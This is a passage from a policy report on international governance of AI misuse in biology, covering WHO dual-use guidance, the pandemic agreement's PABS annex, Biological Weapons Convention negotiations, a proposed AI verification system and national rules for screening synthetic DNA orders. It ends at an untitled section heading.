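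Uganda's experience suggests that raising awareness of the framework is easier than putting it into practice. A country can explain the framework to officials in six months with modest foreign help. It then needs a law, inspectors and a regular budget, which the WHO cannot supply by publishing guidance.

### What the WHO says about AI

None of the WHO's guidance sets a binding requirement for AI tools, and most of it mentions their possible misuse in biology only briefly.

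In 2024 the WHO updated its 2006 laboratory biosecurity guidance, adding advice on cybersecurity and on risks from new technologies, including AI. The advice is for laboratories and the authorities that oversee them. A laboratory might use it to protect sensitive data or control access to automated equipment, but the guidance places no duty on the developer of an AI model that the laboratory uses.

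Since January 2024 the WHO has also had an advisory group on dual-use research. According to the WHO's *Technical Advisory Group on the Responsible Use of the Life Sciences*, the group's 20 members have expertise in subjects that may include AI, virology, ethics and international law. They can recommend priorities and, if the WHO asks, advise on a mechanism for reporting biorisks. The WHO decides whether to act on their advice.

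In September 2025 the WHO met journal publishers and editors and a publisher of preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Participants discussed how they identify risky research, for example by asking authors to declare it or by sending a paper to specialist reviewers. According to the WHO's *Governance of dual-use research*, they named AI as one of the challenges and concluded that they needed more consistent assessments, more expertise in new fields and better management of sensitive data and code.

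Publishers could have most influence on biological AI tools through their policies on code and data. Academic developers often want to publish a paper, and a journal could ask them to explain the risks before they release a model with it. But the participants also recognised that an author whom one journal refuses can submit the paper elsewhere or post the files online. Journals also have good reasons to favour openness, because other scientists need the data and code to check the results.

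The WHO's next publication on the subject, *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (February 2026), adds advice for groups that the framework had covered thinly, namely laboratory leaders, companies, young people and scientists who work on defences against biological weapons. The WHO acknowledged that science often moves faster than regulation, but it did not mention AI. It also noted that no international standard exists for weighing the risks and benefits of dual-use research, so two journals that both follow the framework could reach opposite decisions about the same paper.

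The new answers also refer governments to practical help, such as an online course on dual-use research. The course is available in several languages, according to the InterAcademy Partnership's *New WHO Online Course on Dual-Use Research*. The WHO was still preparing a tool to evaluate how well countries and institutions manage biorisk, which could make it easier to see whether a pilot like Uganda's had changed anything.

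The WHO has separate guidance on AI in health. In January 2024 it published more than 40 recommendations for governments, technology companies and healthcare providers on the appropriate use of large multi-modal models in medicine. These models can work with text, images and other kinds of data. In July 2026 the WHO published *Artificial intelligence-related health research*, on how ethics committees should review studies that involve AI.

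These documents mainly concern patients and research participants. They clearly cover a chatbot that gives a patient bad advice, but a model that helps someone plan an attack fits less well. Ethics committees have a similar limitation, because a team training a protein-design model on existing data may have no human participants and so may never need a committee's approval.

### The pandemic agreement and its missing annex

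The World Health Assembly adopted the pandemic agreement on 20 May 2025. The agreement, which the WHO describes as legally binding, will bind only the countries that ratify it, and it needs 60 ratifications to enter into force. Members postponed the hardest part, an annex on Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing (PABS), and no government can sign or ratify the agreement until they finish it.

The annex is supposed to set the terms of an exchange. Countries that detect a dangerous pathogen would quickly share samples and genetic sequences so that scientists could develop tests, vaccines and treatments, and in return those countries would get fair access to the products. In a pandemic emergency, participating manufacturers would aim to give the WHO rapid access to 20% of what they produced, at least half of it as a donation.

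Negotiators missed their first deadline, the Assembly of May 2026. They agreed to ask for up to another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations*, which reproduces a WHO statement. The July round also ended without agreement. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reported that Anne-Claire Amprou, France's ambassador for global health, joined the leadership of the talks in November. The new target is the Assembly of May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), dated 13 November.

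The central dispute is over what users of the system must promise. Cullinan (2026) reports in *Developing Countries Unite Over Need For Binding Contracts With Pharma* that almost every regional group that spoke at the opening of the September round raised contracts. Developing countries want drug companies to accept binding terms before they receive samples or sequences. They fear that they will otherwise hand over their data and then be among the last to get vaccines, as many were during the COVID-19 pandemic.

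*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) describes the September talks in more detail. Ramakrishnan writes for Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports developing countries' positions, and relies partly on unnamed delegates. By his account, members were close to agreeing on four steps. A country would identify a pathogen and assess its risk, notify the WHO, make samples and sequences available through designated institutions, and attach a permanent identifier to each.

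Countries had not agreed whether any of this would be a legal duty. Many, especially developed ones, wanted notification within 24 hours of identifying a pathogen with pandemic potential. The European Union worried that a government might otherwise keep a discovery to itself because nobody was ill yet. Other countries replied that scientists sometimes find new pathogens in remote animal populations, where they pose no immediate threat, and that governments should be able to assess the risk before reporting. One delegate from a developing country told Ramakrishnan that their side could not accept duties to share while richer countries refused contracts and early access to the benefits.

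### Sharing data and limiting it

The annex is meant to get pathogen data to as many competent scientists as possible, as quickly as possible. Biosecurity specialists want to keep the most dangerous data away from people who might misuse it. The WHO has reason to support both aims, but they can conflict when applied to the same file.

The case for speed is strong. Developers designed some COVID-19 vaccines from the virus's genetic sequence, without waiting for a sample. In a pandemic, a delay of even a few weeks can lead to many deaths. Access controls would probably hurt small laboratories in poorer countries most, because those laboratories have fewer staff to deal with applications.

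Developed countries have pressed for anonymous access to pathogen sequences, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Developing countries object that nobody can enforce a contract against an unknown user. They could also object on biosecurity grounds, because the operators of a database with anonymous users cannot notice a suspicious one or help investigators after an attack. But the dispute that Hindustan Times and Ramakrishnan describe is about vaccines and money, and some of the governments seeking anonymity also signed summit and G7 texts that warn about biological misuse.

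Contracts would help biosecurity only a little. A benefit-sharing contract would commit a company to supply vaccines, but it would not require anyone to check whether a user had a legitimate purpose. Someone who obtained the data properly could also pass a copy to someone who had not signed a contract.

A workable compromise would release sequences from a current outbreak at once, because the pathogen is already circulating and doctors need tests for it, but restrict access to a much smaller set of research data showing which changes make a pathogen more dangerous. Those data are less urgent in an emergency, and proposals to limit the training of AI models tend to single them out. Negotiators were already discussing which sequence databases the WHO should recognise under the annex, and could make this distinction a condition of recognition. They would first have to agree where the boundary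 lies, and adding that question to talks that are already late could delay the whole agreement.

### The American withdrawal

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered the United States to leave the WHO. The withdrawal took effect a year later.

The United States had been the WHO's largest donor, providing nearly $1.3 billion in 2022 and 2023. In May 2025 the remaining members approved a budget of $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027, about a fifth less than the WHO had originally proposed, and agreed to raise their own compulsory contributions. The WHO has had to cut staff and programmes. Work on dual-use research is at a disadvantage when money is short because it competes with outbreaks that are already killing people. The Uganda pilot depended on Canadian money even before the cuts.

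The loss of authority may matter more for AI, because most of the leading developers are American and their government no longer has a vote on what the WHO does. Trump's order also withdrew American negotiators from the pandemic talks, so the agreement will not bind the United States unless a later government joins it. American drug companies could still choose to sign contracts with the WHO, but the US government would have no duty under the agreement to share samples or sequences.

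Some connections remain despite the withdrawal. Members of the advisory group on dual-use research serve in a personal capacity, and the published list includes people from Harvard and Johns Hopkins universities. The American government can also support biosecurity abroad through other channels. It and three other governments paid for the Ugandan workshop on the Biological Weapons Convention through the G7's Global Partnership. Such funding can keep projects going, but donors choose which countries and subjects it covers.

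### A looser network

The Global Health Security Agenda is another such channel. The United States helped launch it in 2014, and it now includes nearly 70 countries, along with international organisations, companies and charities. It has no treaty, and members work together on subjects that interest them.

The Global Health Security Agenda's biosafety and biosecurity group took up AI in 2024. Its *APP3 Statement on the Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* is considerably more specific about AI than the WHO's dual-use guidance. The group supported the WHO framework, asked countries to develop standard guidance on screening synthetic DNA, and called for safeguards on AI models "at scale". It also backed an international forum on AI and biology, an idea from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which now runs one.

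The statement came from a working group of experts and officials, who could write more freely because their recommendations do not bind the network's members. It relied heavily on American policy. The group praised President Biden's executive order on AI and encouraged DNA suppliers around the world to meet American screening guidance, so that they could sell to researchers with American government funding. Trump revoked Biden's order on the same day that he ordered the American withdrawal from the WHO, which shows that a network that relies on one government's rules can lose them when that government changes.

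### Whether a health body can govern misuse

Biosecurity depends partly on finding out what people intend, a skill health officials usually lack. Participants in the Uganda pilot recognised this when they listed the institutions that would need to take part. Their list included the security ministry, the tax authority (which can regulate imports of laboratory equipment) and the Financial Intelligence Authority (which can monitor payments). They chose the science ministry to lead, although the framework came from a health organisation.

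The WHO has tried to build connections with security agencies. It has a second advisory group, on matters where health and security overlap. The WHO says this group met in July 2024 with representatives of INTERPOL, the chemical weapons inspectorate and the UN's disarmament office. These contacts could save time after a suspicious outbreak, but they do not give the WHO power to investigate a crime.

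Such a power might also damage the WHO's main work. The WHO relies on governments to report outbreaks promptly, and some already hesitate for fear of losing trade and tourism. If a report could also lead to an accusation of making weapons, a government would have another reason to wait, even if the cause was an ordinary laboratory accident.

Much of the work of preventing misuse can be done without identifying a suspect, however. A laboratory that keeps track of what it stores and who has access to it is harder to steal from, and a funder that reviews projects in advance may prevent dangerous results from being produced. Health ministries and research institutions can take these measures, and many will accept advice on them more readily from the WHO than from a foreign security service.

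The WHO could easily extend this advice to AI by adding an eighth checklist to its framework, for developers of biological AI tools. The checklist could cover what data a developer left out of training, who tested the model for misuse, and whether to release the model's weights. Large AI companies might ignore it. University teams would find it harder to ignore if their funders and journals adopted the same questions, and universities build many of the tools that company safety frameworks don't cover.

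## The Biological Weapons Convention and the United Nations

The Biological Weapons Convention binds the governments that join it, unlike the WHO's guidance on dual-use research. The Convention is the only treaty that bans biological weapons outright, and it took effect on 26 March 1975. It had 184 members by late 2022, according to CBW Events, which has reported on the Convention's meetings since 2006. Israel has not signed, and Egypt and Syria have signed but not ratified.

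### A ban based on purpose

Under Article I, members may never develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or keep biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, such as medicine or protection against disease. It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes. Article II required members to destroy their existing stocks or turn them to peaceful use. Article III forbids them to transfer banned material to anyone or help other states make it. The 1925 Geneva Protocol expressly bans the use of biological weapons. The Convention's opening articles do not, but its members agreed in 1996 that the treaty rules out their use too.

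The convention restricts biological agents by purpose and quantity, and has no list of forbidden organisms. A laboratory may keep a little anthrax to test a vaccine, but a government would struggle to justify growing tonnes of it. Members have repeatedly confirmed that the ban covers artificial agents as well as natural ones, so a weapon based on an AI-designed virus would be as illegal as one based on smallpox. The bacteria-killing viruses that Stanford and the Arc Institute made with AI were lawful because the researchers had a peaceful purpose.

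The Convention applies less clearly to the AI model itself, which is not a biological agent. The treaty bars governments from using a model to develop a biological weapon, but does not stop a company from training or releasing a model that could help someone else do so. Article III bans assistance to states and international organisations, but does not mention terrorist groups or individuals.

Article IV fills part of this gap by requiring each member to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" the banned activities on its territory. A government could do so through criminal law, laboratory licences, screening of DNA synthesis orders or controls on AI models. But the article does not specify which measures are necessary, so governments can claim to comply whether or not they screen DNA orders. Some members, including Uganda, have been slow to pass any biosecurity law.

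### What the Convention lacks

A ban based on purpose is hard to evade with a new organism, but compliance is also hard to check. Fluegel (2025) explains in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the equipment that makes a medicine can also make a weapon. An observer may therefore be unable to tell a vaccine project from a covert weapons programme, and some experts increasingly doubt that true verification is possible.

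Inspectors can still learn a lot without proving anyone's purpose. In the 1990s, UN inspectors found that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, than its hospitals needed. When they pressed Iraq to explain, it admitted in 1995 that it had run a biological weapons programme. But the UN Security Council had given those inspectors unusual powers after the Gulf War.

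Unlike the treaty on chemical weapons, the Convention has no inspectorate. A member that suspects another of breaking it can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto. Members are also supposed to report each year on relevant laboratories, outbreaks and laws, but nobody checks the accuracy of these reports, which are known as "confidence-building measures".

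The Convention has no technical organisation either. A small UN office, the Implementation Support Unit, runs its meetings, and the official report of the December 2025 meeting names five of the unit's officials and an intern as the secretariat. The Convention also lacks a scientific advisory body, so if one government claims that AI has made weapons much easier to build and another denies it, members have no expert group of their own to assess the evidence.

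The convention's member states once came close to adding inspections. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in the 1990s, but in 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and could expose commercial and defence secrets. The negotiators worked by consensus, so the American refusal ended the talks. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025), several delegates had wanted to continue.

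### The working group of 2022

At the Ninth Review Conference in 2022, members set up a working group to strengthen the Convention. The group's seven subjects include verification, scientific developments, national laws and international cooperation. Most of the negotiation has concerned two proposed bodies, which delegates call "mechanisms".

One mechanism would give members scientific advice. Under the draft covered in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a Review Group would report to members every year and compile its findings for the Review Conference held every five years. Experts would serve as individuals rather than represent their governments. Members could also create temporary groups on particular topics, and AI would be an obvious choice. When the working group met in August 2026, its chair, Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, pointed to recent reports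 of AI-designed viruses and warned of a gap between what science could do and what governments understood.

The other mechanism would organise help for countries that want to develop their biological science and biosecurity. Article X obliges members to cooperate on peaceful uses, but *BWC Article X* (2025), a preprint, notes that each government interprets this duty for itself. A small steering group would oversee the mechanism, a wider group of all members would advise, and a trust fund would collect voluntary contributions. CBW Events suggests judging the mechanism by whether it attracts money that donors would not have given anyway. Very few delegates had asked how to design it to do this.

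Negotiators have developed the two proposals in parallel, even reordering paragraphs so that both follow the same structure. This is probably because some countries care most about scientific review and others about assistance, and neither side wants to concede first. The table shows where the main disputes stood after the August session.

| Subject | Disagreement | Position after August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
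| Transfers of materials and technology | Importing countries want to challenge refused export licences, while exporters want to keep the final decision | Agreement on some wording, but part of the text still open |
| Verification | Whether any future arrangements could be legally binding | Agreement on almost all of the topics for further talks |
| Money for cooperation | Whether donors that are not member states, such as the EU, may contribute | No agreement |
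| Annual reports | Russia wanted members to consider its proposal on military laboratories abroad | Agreement on compromise wording |
| Decisions in the new bodies | How far consensus should apply | The chair had set the question aside |

CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the vast majority of delegations broadly supported the direction of the draft. In December 2025 Iran repeatedly proposed amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier meetings. Russia has also obstructed the annual Meetings of States Parties, which manage the Convention's work between Review Conferences. Since 2022, its objections to how observers take part have prevented members from adopting rules of procedure and holding a substantive discussion.

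The 2025 Meeting of States Parties was planned for three days but closed on the first. Delegations submitted their planned speeches in writing, and of the dozen or so that spoke, none explicitly supported Russia, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025).

The United States has also held up agreement. In August 2026 it opposed contributions from non-member donors and was the only delegation not to accept a compromise on geographical and gender balance among the scientific experts. It also wanted to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that Johns Hopkins University helped write. China had originally wanted members to "endorse" the guidelines and would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge".

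Delegates had formally agreed on about half of the draft in December 2025. By the end of August 2026 the figure was 93.5%, counting passages they had accepted only in informal talks. The group was further from success than that figure suggests, because the remaining text included some of the oldest disputes and governments could withdraw their support for any paragraph if the whole report failed. Ambassador Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who had presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal the process "risks imploding".

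The working group's final session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). Even full agreement there would not create inspections. The December 2025 draft proposed another working group to develop compliance and verification measures, some of them possibly binding, according to *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on the specialist disarmament blog The Trench.

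### The date of the Tenth Review Conference

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) quotes the original instructions, under which members will consider the finished report at the Tenth Review Conference, or at an earlier special conference if they request one. Secondary sources disagree about when the Review Conference will take place. The official calendar in the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists three working group sessions and one annual meeting in 2026, but no Review Conference.

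CBW Events and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) both put the Review Conference in 2027, not 2026, and members are expected to choose the exact dates at their meeting on 14 to 16 December 2026. Missing the opportunity in 2027 could mean a long delay, because the following Review Conference is not due until 2032. Meyer has suggested writing the working group's decisions so that the 2027 conference can put some of them into effect immediately.

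### Trump's AI verification system

President Trump proposed another approach to verification on 23 September 2025, in his *Remarks to the United Nations General Assembly in New York City*. According to the transcript in The Trench, he said that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention "by pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He spent less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech on this and did not explain what the system would examine or who would run it. The proposal attracted attention because the United States had resisted binding verification since 2001. Fluegel reports that Russia called the proposal "brilliant".

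AI could search scientific papers, patents and trade records in many languages for signs of a covert programme, and compare what it finds with the government's declarations. Such a system in the 1990s might have detected Iraq's imports sooner. AI could also help countries with few staff complete their annual reports, which would give analysts more to compare.

AI could not detect work that leaves no trace in the data. A government that hides a laboratory can also keep its results out of journals and buy ordinary equipment through a legitimate company. Even with good data, AI would face the same problem as a human inspector, because a record of a fermenter or a virus experiment does not show what someone intends to do with the results.

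False alarms would be another difficulty. Suppose a system assessed 10,000 laboratories, of which five were working on weapons. If it identified all five and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others, it would produce about 100 false alarms, and roughly 95% of its warnings would be wrong. The Convention gives inspectors no right to visit a laboratory to check whether a warning is correct. Governments would also have to trust whoever chose the data and trained the model. Russia has accused the United States of running weapons laboratories in Ukraine, so it seems very unlikely that either country would accept the results of the other's software.

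American officials gave a fuller presentation on 15 December 2025, at a lunchtime event during the Convention's annual meeting. The flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (UNODA, 2025), described AI and other technologies as having "the potential to contribute" to implementation, verification and enforcement, a more cautious claim than the president's. Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, suggested using AI to improve annual reports, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, investigate incidents and screen DNA orders. According to The Trench, he mentioned verification again in his closing paragraph without connecting it to AI, and the speakers avoided questions about how to test such a system and maintain confidence in it. The United States had not submitted a paper on the plan to the working group that met the week before.

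Fluegel argues that diplomats should treat the speech as a political opening rather than dwell on its technical weaknesses. For example, a president who wants to export American AI might pay to supply it to poorer members for medical research and annual reports, which would be useful even if verification never followed. But the American position on binding rules had changed little by August 2026, when the American delegation was still raising questions about the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification.

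### How one country can stop an agreement

Under the consensus rule, a text passes only if no member objects. The rule has shaped the history of the Biological Weapons Convention since 2001. It also affected a November 2026 conference on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision. The conference took place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified.

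Seven countries, including Brazil, proposed negotiations on binding rules. After a week in Geneva, the members agreed instead to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible instrument, without committing to a binding treaty (Associated Press, 2026). An expert group will recommend what legal status the instrument should have, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Activists mainly blamed Russia, but also the United States. A month earlier, 163 states had supported a call for negotiations in a committee of the UN General Assembly, where decisions need only a majority.

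Ambassador Meyer, who chairs the biological working group, also spoke for Brazil at that conference. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," he said. The biological talks start from a stronger position, since their members already accept a complete ban and disagree about how to support it. But they could also end like the weapons conference, where a large majority wanted a treaty and got a mandate for further talks instead.

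There is a serious case for consensus because powerful states are more likely to stay in a treaty if others cannot outvote them, and rules they reject may not restrain the programmes that matter most. In 2017, supporters of a nuclear weapons ban instead adopted a treaty by vote, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it. A biological protocol adopted without the United States in 2001 would have had a similar weakness, although it would have given its members some experience of inspections.

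The argument is weaker for scientific advice, because an expert report on AI-designed viruses would not oblige any government to disarm or open a laboratory. If members required consensus throughout the new scientific body, one government might be able to block an inconvenient finding. CBW Events reports that individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might do more to control biological weapons. Richard Guthrie, who wrote the report, suggests the Geneva Protocol, which could provide a basis for scientific advice on investigating alleged attacks. The Protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so using it would avoid the dispute over assistance, but many developing countries would see that absence as a reason to oppose the move.

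### The UN's new AI bodies

The UN has also created two bodies that deal with AI in general. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members from all of the UN's regions, with Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Its first session, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, was open to all 193 UN members, and the panel presented its first report there.

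The panel has recognised biological risk. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes an expert discussion held later that month, where participants listed biosecurity among the concerns that the panel's report shares with the International AI Safety Report. But biology is not one of the seven main subjects of the panel's report, which range from the economy to human rights. The panel's next short papers will cover the environment, child safety and how well governance works. Its co-chairs declined to make policy recommendations because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

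There is less sign that the Global Dialogue discussed biological misuse. Its four themes were the opportunities and implications of AI, unequal access, safety, and human rights and oversight. Biological misuse would fit under safety, but Tanner and colleagues do not mention it in their account of the session. UN Secretary-General António Guterres did repeat his call for controls on autonomous weapons in his opening speech.

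Before the Global Dialogue's session, organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention are similarly divided between those that want better access to technology and those that worry about its spread. The Global Dialogue has little time to resolve its own division, since the General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

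The scientific panel, which has a three-year mandate, could also write a short paper on AI and biology before the 2027 Review Conference, with help from specialists in biological weapons. The paper would give the Convention's members a shared account of the evidence while they decide whether to create their own scientific body.

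## Screening of synthetic DNA orders: one standard, many national rules

Governments have a duty under the Biological Weapons Convention to prevent biological weapons within their borders. One way to meet it is to require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which policy documents call synthetic nucleic acids. Of all the measures against the misuse of AI in biology, synthesis screening has come closest to a harmonised restriction. It has an international standard, free software and the support of many companies that would have to comply. But as of June 2026, governments had yet to put a mandate into effect, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

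### How screening works

Laboratories usually order DNA online by sending a supplier the sequence as text. Suppliers that screen orders compare this text with sequences from dangerous organisms and toxins, which officials call "sequences of concern". Most rules set a minimum length for screening, counted in nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA. A lower minimum covers more orders but produces more false alarms, because short stretches of DNA from harmless and dangerous organisms are more likely to look alike.

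The supplier also checks the customer. A reviewer may look at the customer's publications and employer, and search sanctions lists. Because the buyer may not be the person who uses the DNA, US health department guidance recommends that suppliers and resellers verify everyone who receives a sequence of concern, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from the department's preparedness office, ASPR.

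If either check raises a concern, the supplier has to decide what to do with the order. People who develop vaccines and diagnostic tests need DNA from dangerous viruses, so a match does not prove bad intent. The supplier can ask what the DNA is for, then ship it, refuse the order or report it to the authorities. This step depends heavily on human judgement, so two careful suppliers may treat the same order differently.

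Finally, the supplier keeps a record of the order and its sequence. After an incident, investigators could use these records to trace DNA to its source, even if the order had raised no concern when the supplier shipped it.

### Why suppliers are easier to control than software

A DNA supplier has premises, staff and a delivery address for every order, so a government can inspect and fine it. This kind of oversight is harder for open-weight models, which anyone with a copy can run privately.

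IFP and its research partners compared synthetic DNA with more than 200 other places to intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and found none as promising. Nearly every way of engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA, while many other supplies matter only for certain organisms. A DNA order also reveals much more about its purpose than an order for pipettes. Gene-length DNA is hard enough to make that only about 200 companies sell it. About 33% of them are in China, 25% in the United States and 11% in the European Union, so laws in those three jurisdictions could cover roughly 70% of suppliers.

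IFP campaigns for compulsory screening. Chan and colleagues, who are not campaigners, take a similar view and call DNA synthesis a critical control point between design on a computer and physical work.

Screening suppliers' orders does not cover every way of altering DNA, however. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese article based on *Science*'s reporting, quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University, who points out that researchers can alter DNA in many ways without synthesising it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness.

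Benchtop synthesisers make DNA inside a customer's own laboratory, so the order never reaches a supplier. As these devices improve, more of the responsibility for screening has to move to their manufacturers. In June 2026 IFP said that nobody in the world was working full-time on securing the machines.

### The industry protocol and the international standard

Suppliers started screening orders before any government required it. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists synthesised poliovirus and private organisations took the first steps against misuse. By the mid-2000s these organisations had developed screening software for suppliers to use voluntarily.

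In 2009 suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, which now has members in the United States, Europe, Britain and China. Under its Harmonized Screening Protocol, members check sequences and customers, keep records, and refuse or report orders that they cannot justify. The protocol gave later regulators a working model, but a company can avoid it by not joining.

In 2024, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO 20688-2, a technical standard that requires suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen sequences and customers. ISO's biotechnology committee wrote it with experts from national standards bodies. Much of the standard concerns whether customers receive the DNA they ordered, since it covers the production and quality control of synthetic gene fragments, genes and genomes as well as biosafety and biosecurity.

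The ISO standard leaves much of the detail to the supplier, including which software to use, what evidence shows that a customer is legitimate and how to resolve an ambiguous match. Two suppliers could therefore both follow the standard and treat the same order differently. The standard does assign the duty to an identifiable party, which most international texts on AI and biology do not. But it is voluntary, and ISO does not inspect or certify suppliers, so an outside check happens only if a customer, certifier or regulator asks for one.

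Software can make suppliers' practice more consistent than the standard alone does. IBBIS, the Geneva-based organisation that promotes screening, gives away a program called the Common Mechanism and works with suppliers and standards bodies on shared methods. According to Hindustan Times, another service, SecureDNA, screens orders worldwide for free and keeps its database current. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, credits low-cost tools with helping screening spread among suppliers.

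### The American rules

The White House published a screening framework on 29 April 2024. According to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, it applied to anyone who received federal money for life sciences research. Recipients would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed the framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that suppliers had to check each stretch of 200 nucleotides within an order, with tighter requirements due in October 2026, but could choose their own software. Suppliers were also largely responsible for attesting to their own compliance.

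President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework on 5 May 2025. They issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, fifteen months after the order's deadline. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes it as a considerable improvement. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a program that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also confirm each customer's identity, report orders that raise concerns to the authorities, and keep their records for at least eight years. NIST will maintain the list of sequences of concern and test the programs and the suppliers.

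Benchtop machines may run a job only if a verified screening program has authorised it, with limited exceptions for offline use. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines but did not control each job. The new rule applies only to new machines, so those already in laboratories can still run jobs without authorisation. The government encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back these older machines or accept them as trade-ins.

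The penalties apply to recipients of federal funding, who can lose it immediately and become ineligible for more for up to five years. A false claim of compliance can also lead to a fraud case. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have good reason to control what their laboratories buy.

The policy also applies only to federally funded research, so a privately funded laboratory can still buy from a supplier that does not screen. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whom 王 quotes, hopes that suppliers will respond by screening every customer. Many may find this simpler than running two systems, but that gives a supplier with only private customers no reason to screen. A future president could also rewrite the policy without asking Congress.

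Congress could close this gap by passing the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3741; U.S. Congress, 2026), which Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced in January 2026. The bill would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for companies that make and sell synthetic DNA, or sell synthesis machines, to people in the United States. The rules would therefore cover a Chinese or German company with American customers. Auditors would test suppliers at random intervals, and courts could award damages of up to $500,000 against an individual or $750,000 against a company.

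Because a supplier sees only its own orders, the bill would also create a way for suppliers to share information about possible sequences of concern without revealing customers' secrets. It would allow faster reviews for universities with a good record and exempt clearly harmless products from customer checks. It would leave the Commerce Department to set the minimum sequence length for screening. The bill doesn't explicitly say how long suppliers must keep records, although auditors would need them.

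A second bill, H.R. 10197, went to a House committee on 31 August 2026, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and both will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. NTI wants the sponsors to combine them and pass the result early in the next Congress.

### Britain, Europe, New Zealand and China

Outside the United States, governments have mostly reached the stage of guidance or proposals.

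| Rule | Legal force and latest state | What it covers | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework, April 2024 | Condition of federal research funding; replaced in November 2026 | Stretches of 200 nucleotides; customers; sale of benchtop machines | Little enforcement, since suppliers vouched for themselves |
| US policy, November 2026 | Condition of federal research funding; in full force from October 2027 | Orders of 50 nucleotides or more; customers; each job on a new benchtop machine | Loss of funding, up to five years' ineligibility, possible fraud case |
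| US bill S. 3741, January 2026 | Not law | Suppliers with American customers; customer checks; benchtop machines; no length set | Damages of up to $500,000 or $750,000 |
| UK guidance, October 2024 | Voluntary; government has since made compulsory screening a priority | Recommended checks on sequences and customers | None |
| EU Biotech Act, December 2025 | Proposal from the European Commission | Screening as a security measure; details can change before adoption | None until adopted |
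| New Zealand legislation | Introduced, but not in effect by June 2026 | Screening requirements | None until in effect |
| China | Voluntary action by leading suppliers | The industry protocol, for companies that have joined | None for leaving the protocol |

The EU's proposed Biotech Act could matter most because it would apply in 27 countries. The Commission designed it mainly to reduce regulation, but included screening among its security provisions. The European Parliament and member governments still have to agree on a text, so suppliers cannot yet plan around the details.

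China has more gene-length suppliers than any other country. IFP says leading Chinese suppliers have taken significant steps on biosecurity, but thinks further progress will need sustained contact between governments, companies and scientists. ISO is useful because Chinese, American and European experts can work on its standards together, whereas China might resist a rule written by the United States alone.

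Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that access to the American market could lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening without any diplomatic agreement. One German supplier, for example, told IFP that it had started using a premium screening tool because its customers had to buy DNA from a supplier that screened in order to qualify for American research grants. This approach works best on suppliers that want American customers, and it leaves screening in much of the world vulnerable to changes in American policy. Hopkins also recommends that the United States align its rules with ISO standards, which would make compliance easier for companies that sell in several countries.

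### The June 2026 letter

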